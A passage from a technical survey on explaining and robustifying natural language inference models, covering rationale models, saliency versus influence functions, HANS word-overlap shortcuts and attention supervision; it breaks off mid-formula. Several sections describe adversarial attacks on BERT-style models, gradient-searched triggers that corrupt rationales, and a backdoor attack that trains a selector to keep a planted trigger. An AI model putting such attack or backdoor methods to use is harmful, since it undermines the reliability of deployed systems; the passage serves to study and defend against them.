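The same-words argument limits what a person can learn from a highlight, but not what a select-then-predict model can infer, because the predictor receives the selected words in their original order. If the mask keeps all of "The judge was paid by the actor", the predictor has the information to determine who paid whom, unless it ignores word order, as Decomposable Attention does.

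A mask can still remove essential information. The table shows what the predictor would receive if the mask kept only nouns and verbs. The hypothesis in each row is "The actor paid the judge".

| Premise | Correct label | Words left in the premise | Words left in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | entailment | judge paid actor | actor paid judge |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | non-entailment | actor paid judge | actor paid judge |
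| The judge paid the actor. | non-entailment | judge paid actor | actor paid judge |

The top and bottom rows have different labels, but the predictor receives the same words for both. Unless the mask leaves gaps that reveal the passive, the predictor must predict the same label for both rows and get one wrong.

Built-in rationales have a small advantage over highlights computed after the fact. If a select-then-predict model leaves out "was" and "by", a reader knows that its predictor didn't receive the words that mark the passive. A full-input model receives those words even if they get a low score, so a reader can't rule out that it used them.

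### Scoring words and scoring training examples

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) compared highlights of single words with explanations that point to the training examples behind a prediction.

For the highlights they used gradient × input, a form of saliency (a score for how much each input word matters):

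saliency(t) = −∇_e(t) L · e(t)

Here e(t) is the vector that represents word t, and L is the loss for the model's predicted label, which is low when the model is confident. The score −∇_e(t) L · e(t) estimates how much the loss would rise if the vector became zero. A word with a positive score supports the prediction, and a word with a negative score counts against it.

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more during training. Increasing the weight of example i by a tiny amount ε_i would shift the model's parameters θ at the rate

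dθ/dε_i = −H⁻¹ ∇_θ L_i

where L_i is the loss on that example. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It captures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, since the same push moves the parameters further where the loss is flat. Combining this with the effect of the parameters on the test prediction gives

influence(i) = −∇_θ L · dθ/dε_i = ∇_θ L · H⁻¹ ∇_θ L_i

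A positive score means that the model should become less confident in its prediction if it is retrained without example i.

The formula is guaranteed to be accurate only if the model's loss has a single minimum and training has reached it. BERT meets neither condition. Han and colleagues added a correction that makes H invertible and approximated the rest by sampling, but scoring 10,000 training examples for one test input still took about ten minutes on a GPU, so they kept the experiment small. They trained the last four layers of BERT-base on 10,000 MNLI pairs, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, and the model scored 84.6% on MNLI's development set. They then explained its predictions on 30 HANS examples, one from each template. For comparison, they trained a similar model to classify the sentiment of film reviews and explained 50 of its predictions.

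To check whether the influence scores were meaningful for BERT, they removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the model and measured how its confidence in the original prediction changed. The table gives the average change in percentage points over five random starts.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most negative influence | +0.17 | +2.01 |
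| Influence nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the most supportive examples had by far the largest effect, so the scores carry information about BERT. But the check removes 1,000 examples at a time, so it can't show that the top few, the only ones a person would read, are ranked correctly.

### Agreement on sentiment, disagreement on NLI

If word saliency and the influence of training examples both describe the same prediction, their results should be consistent. For each test input, Han and colleagues took the words with the most positive, median and most negative saliency, then looked up the training examples that contained each word and had the predicted label. In sentiment analysis, examples containing the most positive word tended to be more influential than those containing the other two. In NLI the pattern was roughly the opposite.

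They also deleted each word from the test input and recalculated the influence scores. Deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the list of influential examples the most. The table shows how much of the list of the ten most influential training examples (the top 0.1%) stayed the same.

| Saliency of the deleted word | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 46.0% |
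| Median | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The sentiment results were again as expected. In NLI, deleting the word that supposedly counted against the prediction changed the list most. Han and colleagues concluded that the two methods could give very different explanations for NLI, and that influence functions may suit the task better.

Saliency doesn't look like a complete failure in the NLI column, though. It did find words that mattered, since deleting either extreme word changed the list far more than deleting the median word. The methods disagreed about the direction of the effect, but disagreement alone can't show which method is wrong.

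Part of the problem may be the choice of saliency score. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words that determined the label in sentiment and toxicity datasets, then checked whether saliency scores ranked those words at the top. Gradient × input, the score Han and colleagues used, did poorly on BERT, with a precision between 0.29 and 0.59 depending on the dataset and shortcut. The length of the gradient vector, which doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a label, reached 0.87 to 1.00. Gradient × input is therefore unreliable on BERT even for shortcuts that a highlight could show.

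### What the influential examples have in common

One HANS example has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly predicted entailment. The training examples that most supported this prediction included a pair of identical sentences and a pair with the premise "Inverse price caps" and the hypothesis "Inward caps on price". None of the examples that Han and colleagues print turns a passive sentence into an active one, but in all of them the premise and hypothesis share many words. This suggests that the model may have reached the right answer through word overlap, which a highlight on "secretary" and "encouraged" could not have revealed.

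To measure the pattern, they fitted a curve to all the training examples for each test input:

overlap(i) ≈ a · influence(i)² + b · influence(i) + c

If the most influential examples in both directions have high overlap, the curve is U-shaped and a is positive. If overlap is irrelevant, a should be near zero. The average value of a was 0.00328 for HANS examples that the model labelled as entailment and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI examples.

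Han and colleagues then added "not" to the hypotheses of the entailed HANS examples, which made them non-entailed. The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpret this as two shortcuts competing.

But the coefficient for HANS examples that the model labelled non-entailment was 0.00330, almost the same as for entailment. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model still detected the overlap in those cases. The coefficient therefore doesn't distinguish predictions that follow the shortcut from predictions that go against it. Influence partly measures how similar a training example is to the test input as the model represents them, and every HANS example has complete overlap. A model that detected overlap and also used grammar correctly might produce the same curve. Han and colleagues say that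 finding a shortcut in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model exploited it.

A larger test was less favourable to influence functions. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, also trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs but used 1,000 HANS examples. For those that the model wrongly labelled entailment, they measured the overlap between premise and hypothesis in the ten training examples that each method ranked highest.

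| Method of ranking training examples | Average overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 |
| Influence functions | 0.44 |
| Influence functions, normalised | 0.56 |
| Distance in the trained BERT's representation | 0.57 |
| Distance in a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.41 |

Ordinary influence functions barely beat random selection. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the same few high-loss training examples tend to dominate the influence rankings whatever the test input, and normalising the scores prevents this. The study isn't an exact repeat of the earlier one, since its model scored only 71.2% on MNLI and it calculated influence from the last layer alone. I would still give its result more weight, because it used 1,000 examples and the earlier study used 30.

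In the two distance rows, a general-purpose encoder, which groups sentences mainly by meaning, did not retrieve high-overlap pairs for the HANS examples, but the trained BERT's representation did. Training on MNLI had therefore led BERT to represent high-overlap pairs as similar. This is evidence that BERT represents overlap, but it doesn't show that overlap determines its answers.

Influential examples can also help repair a model. *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) made calculating influence about 80 times faster, mainly by limiting the search to a test input's nearest neighbours, and could therefore use the full MNLI training set. Training a BERT model further on selected influential examples raised its HANS accuracy by more than 5.8 points, about 2.5 points more than the paper's baseline.

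### Highlighting words in the training examples

Readers given only a list of influential training examples have to guess what the examples have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore retrieves influential training examples and then highlights the words in them that contribute most to their influence. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word of the training example.

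They avoid highlighting the HANS sentences themselves because the overlap in HANS is complete. A highlight that captured it would mark all the words, and a reader would learn nothing from it. MNLI hypotheses usually contain some words that the premise lacks, so a reader might spot the pattern if the highlights in a retrieved MNLI pair fall only on the shared words.

The test again used 10,000 MNLI training pairs and 1,000 HANS examples, and covered cases that BERT wrongly labelled as entailment. A method succeeded if the top highlighted word in the training example appeared in both its premise and hypothesis.

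| Method of retrieving examples | Method of highlighting words | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Random baseline | 16.7% |
| Normalised influence | None (all words count equally) | 32.0% |
| Normalised influence | Gradient | 37.9% |
| Normalised influence | Integrated gradients | 39.5% |
| Distance in BERT's representation | Gradient | 71.6% |
| Distance in BERT's representation | Integrated gradients | 80.9% |

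Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. With normalised influence, highlighting added only 6 to 8 points over retrieval alone. The distance-based versions did much better. Both retrieval methods had found pairs with similar overlap in the earlier comparison, so most of that gain probably comes from the highlighting.

Even an 81% success rate shows only that the top word was a shared one, not that a person would look at the highlights and think of word overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a user study, but its shortcuts were single words, such as adjectives or first names planted in film reviews. Nine graduate students identified 47.0% of these with the combined method, 31.6% with ordinary highlights and 3.7% with training examples alone. The method also needs test examples on which the shortcut fails. HANS has such examples for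 word overlap, but only because its designers already suspected that shortcut.

### Later tests of highlights

Highlights can expose a shortcut that consists of particular words. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of "not" as a sign of contradiction, which should produce an abnormally high score on that word. Experiments with planted shortcuts mostly test this easier case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small generative model, to classify the reviews. They traced the shortcut to a few attention heads that push the model towards a label when the name appears, and used those heads to score the input words. Word overlap is harder to highlight because, unlike a name, it isn't in a single place in the text.

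Bastings and colleagues chose not to test overlap because they considered word-level shortcuts a more natural fit for highlights. But one of their planted shortcuts resembles the judge and actor problem. Two artificial words appeared in every test input, and their order determined the label. On BERT, using the length of the gradient vector to pick out words found both almost every time, with a precision of 0.96 to 1.00. Even such an accurate highlight doesn't reveal the rule, because the same two words are the right highlight for either label and a reader would still have to work out that their order mattered.

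Readers may also need to know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge whether image classifiers were reliable enough to deploy. Some of the classifiers relied on planted signals. Neither highlights nor rankings of training examples helped participants who had not been told about the possible signals, and neither clearly helped those who had. The study used only images, so it is indirect evidence about NLI, but it tested the same two kinds of explanation that Han and colleagues compared.

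One response, described by Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is to score each pair of words, or pairs of longer spans. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) favours spans meaningful enough for a reader to understand. For the judge and actor sentences, links from each hypothesis word to its copy in the premise would at least suggest that the model was matching words, but those links would be the same for both premises. To show that the model had used the passive, an explanation would also need links within the premise, such as one between "by" and "actor".

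Another response is to state the suspected shortcut as a rule and test it directly. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false for a sentence pair. Such a program can express word overlap because it can compare the premise with the hypothesis, which no set of highlighted words can do. The system first checks whether the classifier predicts the label associated with a pattern unusually often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. Only then does it test the effect of editing the pattern out. Using the confirmed patterns to adjust training raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy by as much as 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa-base's by 4.1 points.

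## Select-then-predict models when distracting text is added

In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested whether selection protects the predictor from misleading text. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into the input and measured how far accuracy fell.

FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, is the closest to NLI of the five tasks Chen and colleagues used. A model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. The passage acts as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, but there is no neutral label. In one example, the claim is "Jennifer Lopez was married", and the passage mentions her marriage to Marc Anthony. Chen and colleagues added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. The correct answer is still "supports", but a full-input model has to process the new sentence and may treat "unmarried" as evidence against the claim. A select-then-predict model can discard the sentence before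 making a prediction.

### Two ways to train the selector

Chen and colleagues compared two existing designs, using one BERT-base encoder as the selector and another as the predictor. On FEVER, both select whole sentences.

VIB, short for variational information bottleneck, limits how much text the selector passes on. The selector gives each sentence a probability of being kept, and training minimises

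E_(z ~ p(z|x)) [−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β KL[p(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is the average prediction error over masks z drawn from the selector's probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by β, which measures how far those probabilities are from a fixed target rate, set to 0.4 for FEVER. A sentence with a 0.4 probability of being kept adds no penalty, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.55β, so being confident about a sentence lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction error. At test time the model keeps the 40% of sentences with the highest scores.

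SPECTRA (sparse structured text rationalization) doesn't sample. It picks the best mask directly:

z = argmax over z′ of [score(z′) − ½‖z′‖²], with at most B sentences selected

For a mask of zeros and ones, ½‖z′‖² is half the number of selected sentences. If a mask's score is the sum of its sentences' scores, a sentence must therefore score above ½ to be worth including. A special solver lets gradients pass through this choice, and the prediction error alone trains both parts.

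VIB must select its full quota of sentences. In a ten-sentence passage with only one sentence about Lopez's marriages, it must choose three others, and the inserted sentence can be one of them. For SPECTRA, B is only an upper limit, so it can select fewer sentences.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of VIB on human rationales, by adding a third term to its loss:

γ Σ −z*_t log p(z_t | x)

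Here z*_t is 1 if annotators marked sentence t and 0 otherwise. The term is zero for unmarked sentences, so it rewards the selector for keeping marked sentences but doesn't directly penalise it for keeping others. The comparison model had an extra output layer that learned to predict the annotators' marks, but it still based its answer on the whole passage.

### The inserted sentences and what to measure

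Chen and colleagues call their insertions AddText attacks and use them only at test time, at the start or end of the passage. The weakest attack inserts random words, the next inserts a random sentence from Wikipedia, and the strongest inserts an adversarial sentence written to resemble the input without changing the correct answer. For FEVER, they created the adversarial sentence by replacing words in the claim, as in the Jason Bourne example. For reviews, they used a short remark about something else with the opposite sentiment, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review.

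The tests add text because selection can protect the predictor only by excluding text. If someone edits the evidence itself, the selector may find the edited passage, but the predictor still has to reason about it correctly.

Besides the loss of accuracy, they measured two properties of the rationale. Gold rationale F1 is its agreement with the human marks, and the attack capture rate is the share of the inserted text that it contains:

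F1 = 2|z ∩ z*| / (|z| + |z*|)

capture = |inserted text ∩ rationale| / |inserted text|

Suppose annotators marked two sentences, and the selector keeps both, plus the inserted sentence and one other. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, which looks respectable, but the capture rate is 100%. Agreement with the annotators therefore doesn't show whether the selector excluded the inserted sentence.

### Smaller losses on four of the five tasks

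Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only about one or two points, including the full-input model's. The adversarial sentences lowered scores much more. The table gives scores before and after the attack, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end. MultiRC asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, and SQuAD asks for the words in a passage that answer a question. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, which uses F1. Neither set of reviews had human marks for training.

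| Task | Full-input | VIB | SPECTRA | Full-input, trained on human marks | VIB, trained on human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | n/a | n/a |
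| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | n/a | n/a |

On FEVER, adding an attack sentence lowered the full-input model's accuracy by 12.8 points and VIB's by 5.2. VIB was less accurate than the full-input model on the original passages but 4.7 points more accurate on the attacked ones. VIB trained with human rationale annotations lost 8.8 points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on every task except hotel reviews. This holds for the size of the drop in score, but a model can also drop less because it started lower. On SQuAD, VIB lost 20.6 points and the full-input model lost 28.1, yet the full-input model scored higher under attack. VIB keeps 70% of the sentences on SQuAD, so it has little room to exclude anything. On MultiRC, all five models scored within about a point of each other under attack, and on FEVER, SPECTRA finished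 below the full-input model. Selection clearly improved accuracy under attack on beer reviews and, with VIB, on FEVER.

### Why the hotel reviews went wrong

The two review tasks gave opposite results, although they look almost identical. On beer reviews, adding one irrelevant remark lowered the full-input model's score from 93.8% to 59.5%, below the 68.9% from always giving the more common label, while the select-then-predict models lost less than six points. On hotel reviews, the select-then-predict models lost 35 and 43 points, and SPECTRA ended at 51.3%, close to random guessing.

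Chen and colleagues traced this to the words in the inserted sentence. The hotel task was to judge cleanliness, and the insertions included sentences such as "My car is very filthy". When the adjective was "dirty" or "clean", VIB's selector included it in the rationale 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", this fell to 50%. The beer task was to judge appearance. In sentences of the form "The tea is horrible" or "The tea is fabulous", the selector chose the adjective only 20.5% of the time.

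The hotel selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described, in this case a car. Because the rationale contains only about 15% of the words, the predictor received "filthy" with little of the surrounding praise to outweigh it, so selection may have made the distraction stronger. On beer reviews, added text also did more damage when its wording was closer to the task. With "The carpet looks really ugly" or "beautiful", VIB fell to 83.1%, although the full-input model fell much further, to 61.6%.

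The attack capture rate is a poor indicator of this failure. VIB's rationales contained only 18.4% of the inserted words on hotel reviews. But if the inserted sentence is "My car is very filthy" and the selector picks only "filthy", the capture rate is just 20%, even though the predictor still receives the word that misleads it.

### What the selector let through

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues sorted the attacked examples by what the selector had kept. In the table, "evidence" means the sentence annotators marked, and the attack sentence is at the start of the passage.

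| Selector kept | VIB: share of examples | VIB: accuracy | VIB with human marks: share | VIB with human marks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
| Evidence and attack | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| Attack only | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | 0.4% | 68.0% |

Both models do best when the selector keeps the evidence and drops the attack. This fits the idea that selection protects the predictor, although the selector may also exclude the attack more easily on examples that are easy for other reasons.

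After training on human marks, the selector kept the evidence in 88% of examples, up from 66%, but it also kept the attack in 88%, up from 56%. The selector seems to have become better at finding sentences that look relevant to the claim, and the attack sentence is a modified copy of the claim. On MultiRC, agreement with the human marks before the attack rose from 15.8 to 36.1, but the attack capture rate also rose from 35.8% to 58.7%, so choosing a model by agreement alone would have favored the one that was easier to distract.

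The position of the attack sentence also matters. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a bias in the training data about where answers usually appear. They report the same pattern on FEVER, but the effect must be small, since VIB's accuracy with the attack at the start (83.0%) is almost the same as its average over both positions (82.6%).

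### Training the selector to leave text out

One remedy for a selector that keeps too much text is to train it on text it should drop. In augmented rationale training, Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. The method needs no knowledge of the attack. With this training, the attack lowered VIB's score on FEVER only from 87.6% to 87.0%, a loss of 0.6 points compared with 5.2 without the training. The version trained on human marks lost 3.9 points instead of 8.8.

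VIB kept the attack sentence in 9% of examples, down from 56%, and kept the evidence slightly more often than before. The improvement is a little surprising because the training sentences had nothing to do with the passage, while the attack sentences imitated the claim. The selector may have learned to reject any sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as one about Jason Bourne in a biography of Jennifer Lopez.

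The same training reduced the loss of the full-input model with the extra output layer only from 14.8 points to 13.1. That model could learn to leave the inserted sentence unmarked, but its answer still depended on the whole passage. This comparison is probably the paper's best evidence that removing the text is what helps. On MultiRC, however, the advantage disappears. The extra training reduced the loss from 7.5 points to 4.5 for the full-input model, but only from 5.0 to 4.6 for VIB trained on human marks.

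In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) went further by training the selector on the attack itself. They used a similar method to turn the claim into a distracting sentence, which they inserted at a random point in the passage. For example, "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" became "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998". The selector here chose single words, and its training labels marked every attack word as one to drop. The table gives their FEVER results for BERT.

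| Model and training | Accuracy before → after attack | Attack words kept | Other words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input, ordinary training | 88.2 → 78.9 | all | all |
| Full-input, attacked examples added | 88.5 → 84.8 | all | all |
| Select-then-predict, trained to drop attack words | 87.1 → 87.7 | 0.2% | 96.7% |
| Select-then-predict, trained on human marks only | 88.0 → 76.7 | 66.7% | 17.8% |
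| Select-then-predict, attacked examples and human marks | 87.5 → 87.5 | 0.5% | 24.4% |

Training the selector to discard the added distracting text removed the damage completely, whereas adding attacked examples to a full-input model's training data did not. Across three datasets and two encoders, the first approach scored an average of 2.4 points higher. With RoBERTa, the stronger encoder, the gain on FEVER was only 0.7 points because the full-input model already handled the distracting text well.

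A selector that keeps 96.7% of the ordinary words is a good filter, but its output is useless as a rationale. The model in the bottom row of the table is more attractive because it filtered out the attack and still narrowed the passage to about a quarter of its words. The same training did not work on MultiRC with RoBERTa, where it left 32.1% of the attack words in the rationale.

Training the selector on human annotations alone did not reliably protect against the attack. That selector kept 60% to 92% of the attack words, depending on the dataset and encoder, compared with 8% to 18% of the other words. Zhang and colleagues explain that this happens because annotators mark the text most relevant to the claim, and the attack text imitates the claim.

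All of these gains are for one known type of attack, and they require the developer to know where the attack words are in the training data. Using random Wikipedia sentences requires less of this knowledge, so Chen and colleagues' result is more encouraging for unforeseen distractions.

### How later papers read the result

Later work often cites Chen and colleagues for finding a weakness. Popovič and Färber write that the study revealed that "rationale supervision leaves models vulnerable to adversarial attacks". They give superficial pattern matching as an example, citing the HANS paper. Whether their claim is right depends on what the models are compared with.

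Models trained on human rationales were vulnerable to distracting text. VIB with human marks lost 8.8 points on FEVER, 5.0 on MultiRC and 30.0 on SQuAD, between 3 and 10 points more than VIB without them. But for most developers the natural alternative is an ordinary full-input model, which lost 12.8, 7.7 and 28.1 points. VIB with human marks was more robust than the full-input model on FEVER and MultiRC and slightly less robust on SQuAD.

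The results in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* are less favourable. Under attack, the selector trained only on human marks beat the ordinary model in two of four combinations of dataset and encoder and lost in the other two. Together, the studies support the claim that human marks don't reliably make a model robust, but not the stronger claim that training on them makes a model worse than one without rationales.

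The reference to pattern matching has less support, because Chen and colleagues did not test SNLI, MNLI or HANS. Their attack is similar to word-overlap shortcuts in that the inserted FEVER sentence resembles the claim and could attract a model that matches words. But a perfect selector could discard that sentence, and HANS has no added text to discard. Its premises are single sentences, so a selector that works on whole sentences, as VIB did on FEVER, would have nothing to leave out.

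Selecting single words could even cause a model to predict entailment wrongly. Take the HANS premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". If the selector drops "The doctor near", the predictor receives "the actor danced" twice and would probably predict entailment. Keeping only the words that match the hypothesis protects a model from an added sentence, but here it removes the actual subject of "danced". Results on AddText attacks therefore don't predict results on HANS. The effect of training on human highlights for NLI itself would need to be tested separately.

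### Changing the rationale without changing the answer

A model can also keep its accuracy while its rationale falls apart. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short strings of words, called triggers, that have this effect on any input. In one version of the attack, the search minimises

−D_z(new mask, old mask) + β D_y(new prediction, old prediction)

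D_z is the mean squared difference between the masks on the original words, and D_y measures the change in the prediction. A low total therefore means a very different rationale with the same answer. The method starts with placeholder words, repeatedly tries replacements chosen using the model's gradients, and keeps those that lower the total. The final attack inserts five words at each of five places in the text.

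On beer reviews, the triggers lowered SPECTRA's accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.1%, but its agreement with the human marks fell from 38.6 to 26.9, and its rationales contained 51% of the trigger words. Hand-written sentences like those of Chen and colleagues lowered the same kind of model's accuracy from 91.1% to 76.9%, while agreement barely changed, from 38.3 to 37.0. So neither accuracy nor agreement alone is enough to show that a model withstands added text.

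In 57% of the affected beer reviews, a model of the type that Lei and colleagues introduced shifted its rationale towards commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens but gave the same answer. The selector may have made the decision itself and signalled it to the predictor through its choice of tokens, a failure that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to degeneration, in which the predictor adapts during training to the noisy choices of a poorly trained selector.

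Models trained on human-marked rationales started with better rationales, but when distracting text was added, they still dropped marked words and selected the distracting text instead. In tests on film reviews and MultiRC, adversarial training aimed at keeping predictions stable did not help much either.

The practical threat is limited because the triggers are mostly gibberish that a reader would notice, and finding them requires access to the model's internals. However, triggers found on one model also worked on others, though somewhat less well.

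An attacker who controls the training data can also use a backdoor attack, which teaches a model to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. Kong, Jiang and colleagues found in *Backdooring Rationalization* that ordinary triggers often failed against select-then-predict models because the selector left them out. The attack succeeded when they searched for triggers suited to each dataset and trained the selector to include them in the rationale. A careful reader may still notice such a trigger, since it appears among the selected words.

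## Training NLI models on the words people highlighted

Highlight supervision means training a model to select or weight the words that human annotators marked. For the VIB selector on FEVER, this supervision improved accuracy on clean text but made the model keep more of the distracting text. Four studies from 2021 to 2023 trained NLI models on the highlights in e-SNLI, and two of them tested the trained models on HANS.

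Training a model to use the words people highlighted is meant to make it rely less on accidental clues such as "nobody". It is less clear that this would help with word overlap, because the words people highlight in an entailed pair are often ones the two sentences share.

### Steering BERT's attention

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used the explanations to change BERT's attention weights, which control how much information each position takes from the others. BERT-base has 12 sets of these weights per layer, called heads, and within each head a position's weights add up to 1. The classifier bases its prediction on a special marker at the start of the input, so Stacey and colleagues supervised the weights this marker gives to the other positions in the final layer.

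First they converted each human explanation into a target. Word i gets e_i = 1 if it appears in the explanation and 0 if it does not, and the target weight is

d_i = e_i / Σ_k e_k

For example, one premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator wrote that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. Apart from function words, the explanation shares "dog" and "swims" with the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" with the hypothesis. Each of these four words gets a target weight of 0.25, and all other words get 0.

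The e-SNLI annotators also highlighted words directly, and the best results came from averaging targets made from these highlights with targets made from the written explanations. For neutral pairs, Stacey and colleagues used only the words from the explanations. Annotators could highlight only the hypothesis in these pairs, so a target made from their highlights would teach the model to ignore the premise.

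Training then minimises

Loss = Loss_NLI + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

Loss_NLI is the usual prediction error, a_hi is the weight that head h gives to word i, and H is the number of supervised heads. Suppose a head gives 0.1 to each of the four target words and the remaining 0.6 to a full stop. The squared differences from the target weights add up to 4 × 0.15² + 0.6² = 0.45, and they fall to 0 if the head gives 0.25 to each target word. λ = 1 worked best for BERT.

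Attention heads have different functions, so forcing all twelve into the same pattern could do harm. Stacey and colleagues supervised one head at a time to see which benefited most, then supervised the top 1, 3, 6, 9 and all 12 heads together. Supervising the top three worked best. This search takes little compute but may miss a better combination.

The trained model needs no explanations at test time. The highlights influence what it learns, but it still takes the full input.

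### A small gain on most test sets

Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on 550,152 SNLI pairs, 25 times with the supervision and 25 times without. The table gives the average accuracies. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Of the two MNLI sets, one covers genres that appear in MNLI's training data and the other covers genres that don't. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool NLI models. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the share of the ordinary model's errors that the supervision removed.

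| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Supervised BERT | Change in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 | 3.8% |
| MNLI, matched genres | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| MNLI, other genres | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 | none |

The gain on HANS is the largest of the five in points but has the weakest statistical support. Its p-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05, but testing seven datasets gives seven chances of a lucky result. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by seven, to about 0.007. The SNLI and MNLI gains passed this stricter test, but the HANS gain did not. If both sets of 25 runs varied about equally, a p-value between the two thresholds implies a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.8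 points on HANS. The average gain there is therefore smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the same code.

The improvement is also small. HANS has thirty templates, each accounting for 3.3 points, so a model that learned to handle half of one more template would gain as much.

A control experiment shows that the content of the explanations mattered. Any extra constraint on attention might help by reducing overfitting, so Stacey and colleagues tested this by shuffling the target weights within each sentence, which taught the model to attend to the wrong words. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.50% on SNLI, 78.84% on SNLI-hard, and 71.23% and 71.5% on the MNLI sets. They give no HANS score for this control, so it doesn't show whether the choice of words caused the gain on HANS.

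Stacey and colleagues suggest that the supervision reduces reliance on the hypothesis alone. The premise and the separator after it received 23% of the measured final-layer attention in ordinary BERT and 51% with all twelve heads supervised. This could explain why the gain in points was twice as large on SNLI-hard as on the full SNLI test set. But ordinary BERT's error rate was also twice as high on SNLI-hard, so the supervision removed nearly the same share of errors on both sets. The shares are similar across the first five rows, which looks more like a slight overall improvement than the loss of a particular shortcut.

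The effect on attention is also a reason to expect little from this method on HANS. With three heads supervised, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28.1% to 43.5%, while the share on auxiliary verbs such as "was" fell from 8.2% to 3.1% and the share on prepositions and similar words fell from 7.8% to 5.0%. Auxiliaries and prepositions distinguish "The judge was paid by the actor" from "The judge paid the actor". The model may still use them, since earlier layers can add information about "by" to the vector for "actor", but the supervision doesn't reward it for doing so.

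### Training for three goals at once

In *REFER* (2023), Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained a selector and a predictor together for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility. Both are BigBird-Base encoders, which resemble BERT but accept longer texts. The selector scores every word and keeps the highest-scoring words, a fixed percentage of the text, as the rationale r.

Let CE(t) be the prediction error when the predictor reads text t, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The combined loss is

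L = CE(x) + α_s L_suff + α_c L_comp + α_p L_plaus

where

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(r) − CE(x)) + m_s

L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x \ r)) + m_c

L_plaus = −Σ r*_t log s_t

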